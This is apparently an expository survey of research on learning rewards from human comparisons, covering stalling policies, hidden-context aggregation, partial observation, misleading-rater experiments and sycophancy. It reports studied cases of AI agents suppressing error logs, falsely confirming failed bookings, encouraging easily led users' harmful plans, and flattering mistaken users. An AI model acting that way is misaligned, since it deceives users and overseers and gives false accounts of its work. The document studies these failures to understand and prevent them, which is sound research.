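People seldom judge a clip only by what happens in it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She could make the same choice because she prefers the taste of vegetables or because she prefers ice cream but is thinking of her health. In the first case a helpful assistant would cook vegetables more often, and in the second it would look for a healthier ice cream.

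A system that seeks what people regard as progress can mistake a means for an end. Marklund and colleagues built a three-state example in which this mistake leads to the worst possible result. The system starts in a waiting state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε (epsilon) and reaches a halfway state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay put or move on to the goal, where the reward is a large number M. After the goal it returns to the waiting state.

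Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A system that always tries to move on spends on average 100 steps waiting, one step halfway and one at the goal. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to reach the halfway state and stay there, which earns −1 a step.

Now suppose the reward model scores the halfway state 5 instead of −1, as partial credit for getting there. Staying halfway then scores 5 a step, while going round to the goal scores 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step. A policy trained to maximise the score will therefore stay halfway, even though the partial credit is only a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal.

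Comparisons can easily produce such a credit. Raters might compare single steps from the same starting point and sensibly consider what they expect to follow, while the developer fits the usual choice model, which assumes that raters count only the reward inside the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the fitted reward of each state will equal its expected future reward plus a constant. With the waiting state at 0, the halfway state gets about 97, because it is one step from the goal, and the goal gets about 99. The reward model then predicts all the raters' choices correctly, but the policy trained on it never reaches the goal.

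With longer clips, the fitted reward becomes a mixture of the true reward and the expected future reward, but with the numbers above, just over 2% of the latter is enough to make the policy stall. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed share of expected future reward, however small, the policy stalls once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Their proofs cover only this example, and they expect real mixtures to be messier than their definition allows. But they identify two features that make an environment vulnerable: the system cannot return to the goal often, and it can stay in an unrewarding state that leads to the goal. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional sessions. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for increasingly long periods. If the reward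 model assigned reward to the first minute, a therapist who repeatedly asked for that minute would score higher, since a cured patient leaves and generates no more reward.

The closest real case comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine video games. In one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues report that the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, which they attribute to a reward model that assigned higher reward for being close to the key. The clips lasted about 1.7 seconds, so most would not have shown the agent getting the key. The usual formula predicts that raters will be indifferent between two clips in which the player wins nothing, but Van Roy (2025) points out in his lecture notes *Reward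 Learning* that people are more likely to choose the clip that gets closer to the prize.

The ladder example is weaker evidence for the effect of human foresight than it seems. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' runs, the "rater" was a program that chose between clips using the game's true score, with no expectations about what would happen next. If the stalled agent came from one of those runs, human foresight was not the cause. Ibarz and colleagues also told their human contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In some runs, they automatically labelled clips from expert demonstrations as better than the agent's own, which would reward climbing the ladder without anyone having judged it.

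The three-state example does not support premise 2, because the rater in it makes no mistake. She wants the system to reach the goal and prefers steps that lead there, so her verdicts agree with her values. The developer mistakenly treats her verdict on a step as a reward that the system can collect every time it repeats the step. If she compared a thousand steps of stalling with a thousand steps of going round, she would reject the stalling. This is a prediction gap, but more comparisons of single steps would never close it.

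Chatbots are probably less exposed to this problem as long as the reward model scores each answer once, because the policy cannot collect the same credit repeatedly. An assistant that holds long conversations or works through a task in many steps is more like the agent on the ladder.

### Two other models of how people choose

The repair is to change the choice model. The usual one scores a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose the bootstrapped return:

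score of a clip = rewards during the clip + V(state in which the clip ends).

V is the reward that the rater expects from that state onwards. The developer fits both parts to the comparisons, then trains the policy on the rewards alone.

Comparisons can separate the two parts because V depends only on where a clip ends. Suppose one clip goes straight from the halfway state to the goal, and another waits a step first. Both end at the goal, so V cancels out. Raters prefer the first clip, which shows that waiting in the halfway state carries a penalty.

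Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under two assumptions, any reward that fits the rater's choices in this way also ranks whole futures as she would, even if her expectations are wrong. The first assumption is that some reward function captures what she wants. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it.

They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters, both of whom wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One rater falsely believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she valued every corner highly. The two raters made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was slower when expected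 future rewards were larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same square.

This makes mistaken approval weaker evidence that value learning has failed. A rater who picks a worse plan because she expects it to work has a false belief, but her choice can still be good evidence of what she wants if the choice model accounts for that belief. However, the method needs clips that at least partly show whether she is getting what she wants. The simulated raters also followed the choice model exactly, which real people may not do.

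W. Bradley Knox and colleagues had earlier proposed another model, based on regret. As Marklund and Van Roy describe it, the rater compares each action in a clip with the best one available at that moment, and prefers the clip whose actions fall short by less in total. This model also removes the incentive to stall. In the three-state example, waiting halfway has a regret of about 1.97 a step and moving on has none, so a policy that minimises regret moves on. But Marklund and colleagues report that when Knox and colleagues trained agents on approximations of regret, the agents did poorly in a set of test environments.

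The regret model also requires the rater's beliefs to be correct. Suppose a robot has to reach treasure on the right side of a grid. The rater believes that it can leave on the left and reappear on the right, but a wall blocks the left edge. She therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A system that has a correct map, and treats the rater as having one too, can explain her choice only by inferring that she wants the robot on the left. It then sends the robot left, away from the treasure.

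Marklund and Van Roy worked out which of the three models recovers a rater's goals from unlimited data, depending on how the rater actually chooses. For raters who choose by regret, they assume the system has an accurate description of how the environment works.

| Model the developer fits | Rater chooses by partial return | Rater chooses by regret, true beliefs | Rater chooses by regret, false beliefs | Rater chooses by bootstrapped return |
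|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | yes | no | no |
| Regret | not always | yes | no | not always |
| Bootstrapped return | yes | yes | no | yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every column, because the partial return is the special case of it where V is zero everywhere. None of the models works for a rater who chooses by regret and has false beliefs.

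### What a single score does with many raters

The theorem also assumes that all the raters want the same thing. If they don't, a choice rate of 73% may not mean a difference of 1 point, because the reward model cannot distinguish raters' errors from their disagreements.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she was following. They prove that when there is hidden context, the fitted score ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which raters prefer it to the other answers, so it doesn't reflect how much they care.

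Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. The majority gains a little, but the poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

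Suppose 80% of the customers are well off and lose 1 point if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the poorer 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gains customers an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But four in five choose the answer that leaves it out, so that answer's fitted score is higher by log 4, or about 1.4. The gap would be the same if the poorer customers gained 1,000 points instead of 10.

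Hidden context does not do this kind of damage when it adds the same sort of random variation to every answer, as a rater's mood might. The fitted score then still ranks answers by their average benefit. Outside such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can be sure of recovering the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They don't claim that average benefit is always the better standard, since it gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

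Borda count can favor an answer that would lose a majority vote. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model will therefore score B highest, although most raters prefer A. Without C, A would have won.

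Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the three who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport their preferences, a long-known weakness of Borda count in elections.

In the college example, each student's choice agrees with what she wants, which is what matters for premise 2. A departure from what the students value appears only when the developer merges their choices into one score, and only relative to some standard for weighing one student's interests against another's. Critics can fairly say that the merged score is not what the raters value as a group, but they cannot conclude that the individual verdicts are mere approval. A system that learned from the same students' behaviour would also need a rule for combining what it learned from each student.

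Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer, wider where raters seem to disagree. They tried it on a set of comparisons published by Anthropic, in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained the reward model without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They then tested it on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of the pairs.

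When they instead judged each answer by the bottom end of its range, one version of the new model preferred the harmful answer in only 13% of the pairs. A second version improved less, to 20%. On harmless prompts, the first version picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, against 68% for the ordinary model. These figures are for reward models, and Siththaranjan and colleagues infer from them how a chatbot trained on the scores would behave.

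## What comparisons teach when raters see only part of the behaviour

Raters often see only part of what a system has done. When ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, the user can click thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the pages behind the answer. A coding assistant may run many commands before it reports that the job is finished. In such cases even unlimited comparisons may not reveal the best policy. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF teaches instead. They kept the other idealised assumptions, including the logistic formula and a single rater with fixed goals, so any failure in their model comes from what the rater can't see.

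### Choosing by what seems to have happened

In the model, the system passes through a series of states, such as "drivers installed" followed by "second package failed". The rater sees an observation of each state, such as a line in a log. She forms a belief, which gives a probability to each series of states that could have produced those observations. To choose between two stretches of behaviour, she averages the returns of the possible series for each stretch, weighted by their probabilities, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two averages.

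Suppose a user gives a system a job that it may not be able to finish. If it stops early and honestly reports partial work, the result is worth 1 to the user. A finished job is worth 5. If the system fails and deletes the error messages, the result is worth −1. The log looks clean after a success and also after a hidden failure. A rater who sees a clean log, and believes with probability p that the job succeeded, values it at

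5p + (−1)(1 − p) = 6p − 1.

The honest report looks worth 1, so the clean log looks better once p exceeds 1/3. At p = 0.8, the clean log looks worth 3.8, and by the formula she will choose it over the honest report 94% of the time. If she knew the log hid a failure, she would choose the honest report 88% of the time.

Standard RLHF treats her choices as though she had seen everything. It assigns every stretch of behaviour that ends in a clean log the same return, 2.8 points above that of the honest report, whether the job succeeded or failed. More comparisons make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if each state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater on average. The reward model predicts her choices perfectly, so the failure is entirely a judgement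 gap.

Partial observation misleads a rater only if she is also wrong about what she can't see. Suppose a system always attempts the job and cleans the log, but succeeds one time in ten. Its behaviour is worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.4 on average. A rater who knew this would set p at 0.1, value the clean log at −0.4 and prefer the honest report, even though she sees no more than before. Lang and colleagues show that if raters knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, RLHF would maximise the true return even if they observed nothing. They call this case unrealistic. Raters would have to keep up with a policy that changes throughout training.

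The rater in this model rightly values a finished job and dislikes a hidden failure, but her choices also depend on a mistaken belief. She would change her mind if she saw the error messages, so her approval differs from her considered approval. The difference is systematic, as premise 2 of the critique requires, but better information would remove it.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

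Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of rater error. Overestimation error is how much better a stretch of behaviour looks to the rater than it is, and underestimation error is how much worse it looks. At p = 0.8, a hidden failure looks 4.8 points better than it is, and a real success with a clean log looks 1.2 points worse.

They then define two faults by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best:

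- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the rater than the truly best policy and has a larger average overestimation error.
- A policy shows overjustification if it is worse than the truly best policy and has a smaller average underestimation error.

Lang and colleagues follow a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which requires no intention to deceive.

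Overjustification is the less obvious fault, because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour detailing last week's work, the adviser understands it better, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next. The same can happen with the log. If the rater is suspicious and sets p at 0.2, a clean log looks worth only 0.2, even after a real success. A system that can attach a long proof of success, which reduces the value to the user by 1 point because it takes time to read, will produce a result that is worth 4 and looks worth 4. RLHF selects this over a plain success worth 5.

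Their main theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under that assumption, a policy that looks best but is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that is truly best but does not look best.

The proof starts from the fact that the amount by which a policy looks better than it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so this amount must grow. That requires the overestimation error to rise or the underestimation error to fall.

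The theorem does not establish how often the two policies differ, or by how much. If the best policy also looks best, RLHF can find it even though the rater sees little. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which the best available policy still looks better than it is. But leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem, because their analysis also covers direct preference optimisation.

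### Installing software for a rater who reads the log

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an agent that installs software. The agent must install graphics drivers, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on a graphics card. Success with CUDA adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also try the installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If that attempt fails, the log contains no message about CUDA, and the rater can't tell whether the agent failed or never tried. In the cases they tested, a hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the rater dislikes the hiding as well as the failure.

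Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time, and that a rater who sees no message about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. With ordinary logging, an attempt is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 on average, and the rater's estimate is the same. With errors suppressed, an attempt is worth only 3. But the rater values a log with no CUDA message at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping after the drivers and −5 for a hidden failure, whereas a visible failure is worth −4. The rater's estimate for suppressing errors is therefore (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to suppress them, which is called deceptive inflation. With these numbers, ordinary logging looks better only if a rater who sees no CUDA message is more than 83% sure that the agent hid a failure.

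A more suspicious rater does not always lead to better behaviour. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, and the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the best choice is to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the rater now values at −4.4. The rater correctly values an attempt with ordinary logging at −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt. This is overjustification, because the agent makes a visible attempt that will probably fail only to keep the rater from assuming something worse.

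Lang and colleagues trained agents with simulated raters across a range of penalties and levels of suspicion. In the CUDA example, the agents switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the predicted points. In a second example, where a successful installation normally leaves no message, the predictions were right in all but four cases. These runs confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about how people read logs.

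### Correcting for the rater's beliefs

The problem arises partly because the developer's choice model assumes that the rater sees everything. A developer who knew what the rater believes on seeing each log could include those beliefs in the model and look for returns that explain the rater's choices. This correction accounts for what the rater thinks happened out of sight, much as Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return accounts for what a rater expects to happen after a clip ends.

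Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four cases, two from each software example. In each case, they gave the learning algorithm the simulated rater's exact choice rates and beliefs. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. In the fourth, where the CUDA installation had an even chance of success, the corrected agent still hid its errors.

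It failed because the comparisons did not contain the answer. In the invented example with p = 0.8, the rater's choices show that a clean log is worth 3.8 to her if the honest report is worth 1. A developer who knows that p is 0.8 can conclude only that

0.8 × (value of success) + 0.2 × (value of a hidden failure) = 3.8.

This equation holds if a success is worth 5 to the rater and a hidden failure −1, but it also holds if they are worth 3.5 and 5. With the second pair of values, she would prefer a hidden failure to a success. Both pairs predict the same choices between clean logs and honest reports, so collecting more of those comparisons can't show which pair is right. If she sometimes saw a success with proof attached, and the developer knew how much value to subtract for the effort of reading the proof, the developer could infer from her choices that a success is worth 5 and therefore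 that a hidden failure is worth −1.

Their general theorem has the same form. If the rater's beliefs are known exactly, unlimited comparisons determine the returns up to a constant and an "ambiguity". This ambiguity is the set of changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average to zero under every belief the rater might form. In the CUDA example, a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore show only the average value of these two outcomes, and a reward function that greatly favours suppressing errors fits them perfectly. The other software example has no ambiguity, because the values of its visible outcomes determine the rest.

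Some of the returns that fit a rater's choices can lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF would choose. Lang and colleagues attribute one of their three successes to luck, because the theory left the answer open in that case too. But they prove that where there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

It is harder to find out what raters believe. Beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody holds a probability for every possible state of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest that people instead form expectations about the few features they care about. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this idea by representing a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each was present. The developer would then attribute her verdict to the behaviour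 she believed she saw, rather than to what the system did. This work is also theoretical. It may be cheaper to let raters see everything in a small share of cases and combine those verdicts with many based on partial views, an option Lang and colleagues also mention.

### The hand in front of the camera

The simulated robot hand of 2017, which only seemed to grasp an object, fits the model closely. Raters watched through one camera, so a hand between the camera and the object looked much like a successful grasp. A developer who knew about this mistake could have treated their approval as evidence that they wanted the object grasped. OpenAI took the simpler course of adding depth cues to the picture.

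OpenAI presented the hand as an anecdote with a short clip and gave no figures for how often it misled raters. It concluded that the method can do no better than the raters' sense of which behaviour looks correct. In this case the developers could tell what had gone wrong because they could view the simulation from another angle.

The robot hand is an early example of a rater-directed Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues measured a different effect, overoptimisation, without human raters. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure the score that training maximises, people's verdicts, and how good the behaviour actually is. If the score rises while the verdicts stay the same or fall, only the reward model has gone wrong, and people who inspect the output can reject it. If the score and the verdicts both rise but the behaviour doesn't improve, the effect is rater-directed.

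### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made all three measurements with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

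The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, in separate runs. One was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, and the other on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question as in the task. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they imitated the raters with a rule. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule matched raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched one another, and better than actual correctness did.

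The 45 final judges had supplied none of the training signal. Thirty-five, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. The other ten, engineering and computer science students, had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced each one, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

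| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

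Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. In the second row, raters ended up wrong more often than chance.

The raters did not put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task for both models, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

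Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer might contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that persuaded one rater to agree. The programs it wrote also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

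### A rerun with the whole story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this experiment and found serious faults in its code. The training program had cut each story to roughly its first 480 tokens. When they used GPT-4o to compare the cut and full versions, it rated between 86% and 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, with none of the story. The policy seldom had enough information to determine the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so training could reward little except a persuasive style. In their reruns with the original set-up, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

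They then repeated the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The reward model's score rose as before, but accuracy now rose with it, from 49% to 72%. In a further run, they kept the new model and the reasoning but hid the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the score rose. Access to the story therefore accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, while the new model or the reasoning step was enough to stop the decline.

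Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. They argue that there is little reason to expect a policy that no longer exploits the reward model to mislead people, which is plausible but untested. Their critique weakens the programming result less. The original code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they write in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the forum version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

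Wen and colleagues replied in the same post that cutting long texts is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may have to do it. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Their original paper did not mention this choice and presented the set-up as ordinary practice.

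If withholding the story was a fair imitation, the experiment tests a severe form of partial observation, in which the judge sees the argument but not the story. Lang and colleagues' theorem predicts trouble in that case, and Wen and colleagues found it. But the rerun shows that we can learn little from the reading results about RLHF when the reward model can check the answer. Less trouble once the missing text is restored is also consistent with the theory. The experiment is still good evidence that training on a judge with poor information can make real people approve of more mistakes, but it is weak evidence about how often commercial training does so.

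Only the rerun used a newer model, and even that one, Llama 3.1, dates from 2024. More capable models could make better use of a full text, as Llama 3.1 seems to have done, but they could also write mistakes that are harder to find. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

### Users who never see the failed booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on users' votes instead of hired raters' verdicts. The votes were single thumbs up or thumbs down, not comparisons, but they raise the same question about approval. One language model, usually Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, simulated every user and cast the votes, while another copy of Llama 3 played the chatbot. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with good votes and away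 from those with bad ones.

One of their four settings closely matches Lang and colleagues' software example. The user asks the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it carried on as if nothing had happened or discouraged the user from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

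The researchers tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. With this second judge in place, the chatbot in the booking setting stopped giving false confirmations but learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter caught less easily. Mixing in ordinary safety-training data helped little in the setting where they examined this most closely, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

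In another setting, users wanted a therapist's approval for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. Some users were easily led and gave good feedback when the chatbot encouraged them, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easily led, the chatbot learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible. Tests of the chatbot's average behaviour did not reveal the effect, as its scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those before training.

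Letting raters see more of the behaviour would help in the booking case but not in the therapy case, where the user already reads the whole reply and approves of it. The therapy case resembles that of the woman who preferred to hear that her business plan was visionary. The harm may come after the user has voted. Whether feedback collected later would be better is a separate question.

Since Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour in these situations, the experiment can't show that real users do so. They argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users do. Their evidence on the critics' premise 3 is stronger. Training began with a chatbot that almost always behaved well, and within a few rounds the chatbot had learned the replies that exploited its users' weaknesses. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest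 of which had 27 billion parameters. But training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two turns.

Williams and colleagues say that feedback from paid annotators is safer in one respect than feedback from users. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so training can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. Users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and the chatbot can adapt to it. Micah Carroll, who co-wrote both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues, makes a similar distinction in the critique. He and his co-authors there accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' votes. But they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiments show much about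 how far it happens in ordinary training with paid annotators.

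## Sycophancy as evidence about what raters' choices contain

A sycophantic AI system endorses a user's stated or implied view against the facts or sound judgement. Sycophancy tests the critique in cases where the rater can read everything she is judging. If raters reward agreement with mistaken users, and training amplifies it, then premises 2 and 3 both hold for a common kind of behaviour. But the system may have learned sycophancy from something other than raters' choices, and a rater may be right to choose the more agreeable answer, because users are often correct.

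### What 15,000 comparisons rewarded

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and criticised the same argument when the user claimed to dislike it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 admitted a mistake on 42% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 98%. The assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers to right ones. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the real poet when asked.

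To find out whether comparisons encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset that Anthropic had published, in which raters had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

P(A over B) = logistic(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

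where φ is 1 if A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are level. Each α measures how strongly a feature attracts raters when the others are equal. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer raters preferred, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was stronger. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which is a difference in reward of about 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Raters also favoured truthful answers. An answer that endorses a user's false belief therefore gains from agreeing with the user but loses from being untrue, and these results don't show which effect is larger for a given question.

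### Agreement with users who are right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated agreement with mistaken users from agreement with correct ones, which the 2023 analysis had not done. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each user's claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In two checks, the model's ratings matched human judgments of whether an answer was wrongly agreeable about 92% of the time.

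They applied it to hh-rlhf, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. Their measure is how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
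| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In most comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was warranted, so that part is not evidence of a gap between approval and value.

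The last column is better evidence for premise 2, and its results differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that challenged them. These annotators also preferred the less agreeable answer, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the voters picked whatever they personally liked, whereas the annotators may have paid more attention to values when judging. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But it does show that the preference for unwarranted agreement depends on who is asked and how.

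Raters who reward agreement only when the user is right can still produce a sycophantic system. If most users in the data are right, the reward model may learn to favor agreement even when the user is wrong. The raters would have rejected those answers, so this is a gap between the model's predictions and the raters' choices, and comparisons involving more mistaken users should narrow it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data for this reason, but did not train any models on rebalanced data.

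### Raters who could not look things up

Sharma and colleagues also measured how often people and a reward model prefer a persuasive falsehood to the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. "Climate change is a hoax" was among the easiest, and the belief that the sun looks yellow from space was among the hardest. For each misconception, they compared a sycophantic answer with two kinds of truthful answer: a bare correction, which was little more than "I don't think that's right", and a helpful one that explained the mistake. To get a strong sycophantic answer, they had a model write 4,096 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

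The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. The sycophantic answer was a detailed paragraph and the correction was a single unhelpful sentence, so this is weaker evidence of a bias toward sycophancy than it seems. The reward model usually scored a helpful correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

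The researchers then had five crowd workers compare the sycophantic answer with the helpful correction for each misconception. The workers tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not check anything online, and they were not the users who had stated the misconception, so the sycophantic answer did not flatter them. When they chose it, they most likely believed it, so the experiment is weak evidence that people want to hear falsehoods. As with the medical summary, a few minutes of checking might have changed their choice.

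### When training makes agreement more common

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training passes on a bias in the comparisons. They start from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty. Let the strength of optimisation, s, be 1 divided by the weight on that penalty. The policy that maximises this objective is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(s × reward), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

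Now take a question from a user with a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that don't. Let p be the share that agree at the start. Let m₁ be the average of e^(s × reward) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among the others. After training, the share that agree is

p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Shapira and colleagues express the same result as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities go up and down together:

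change in agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(s × reward)) / average of e^(s × reward),

with both terms calculated over the starting policy's answers.

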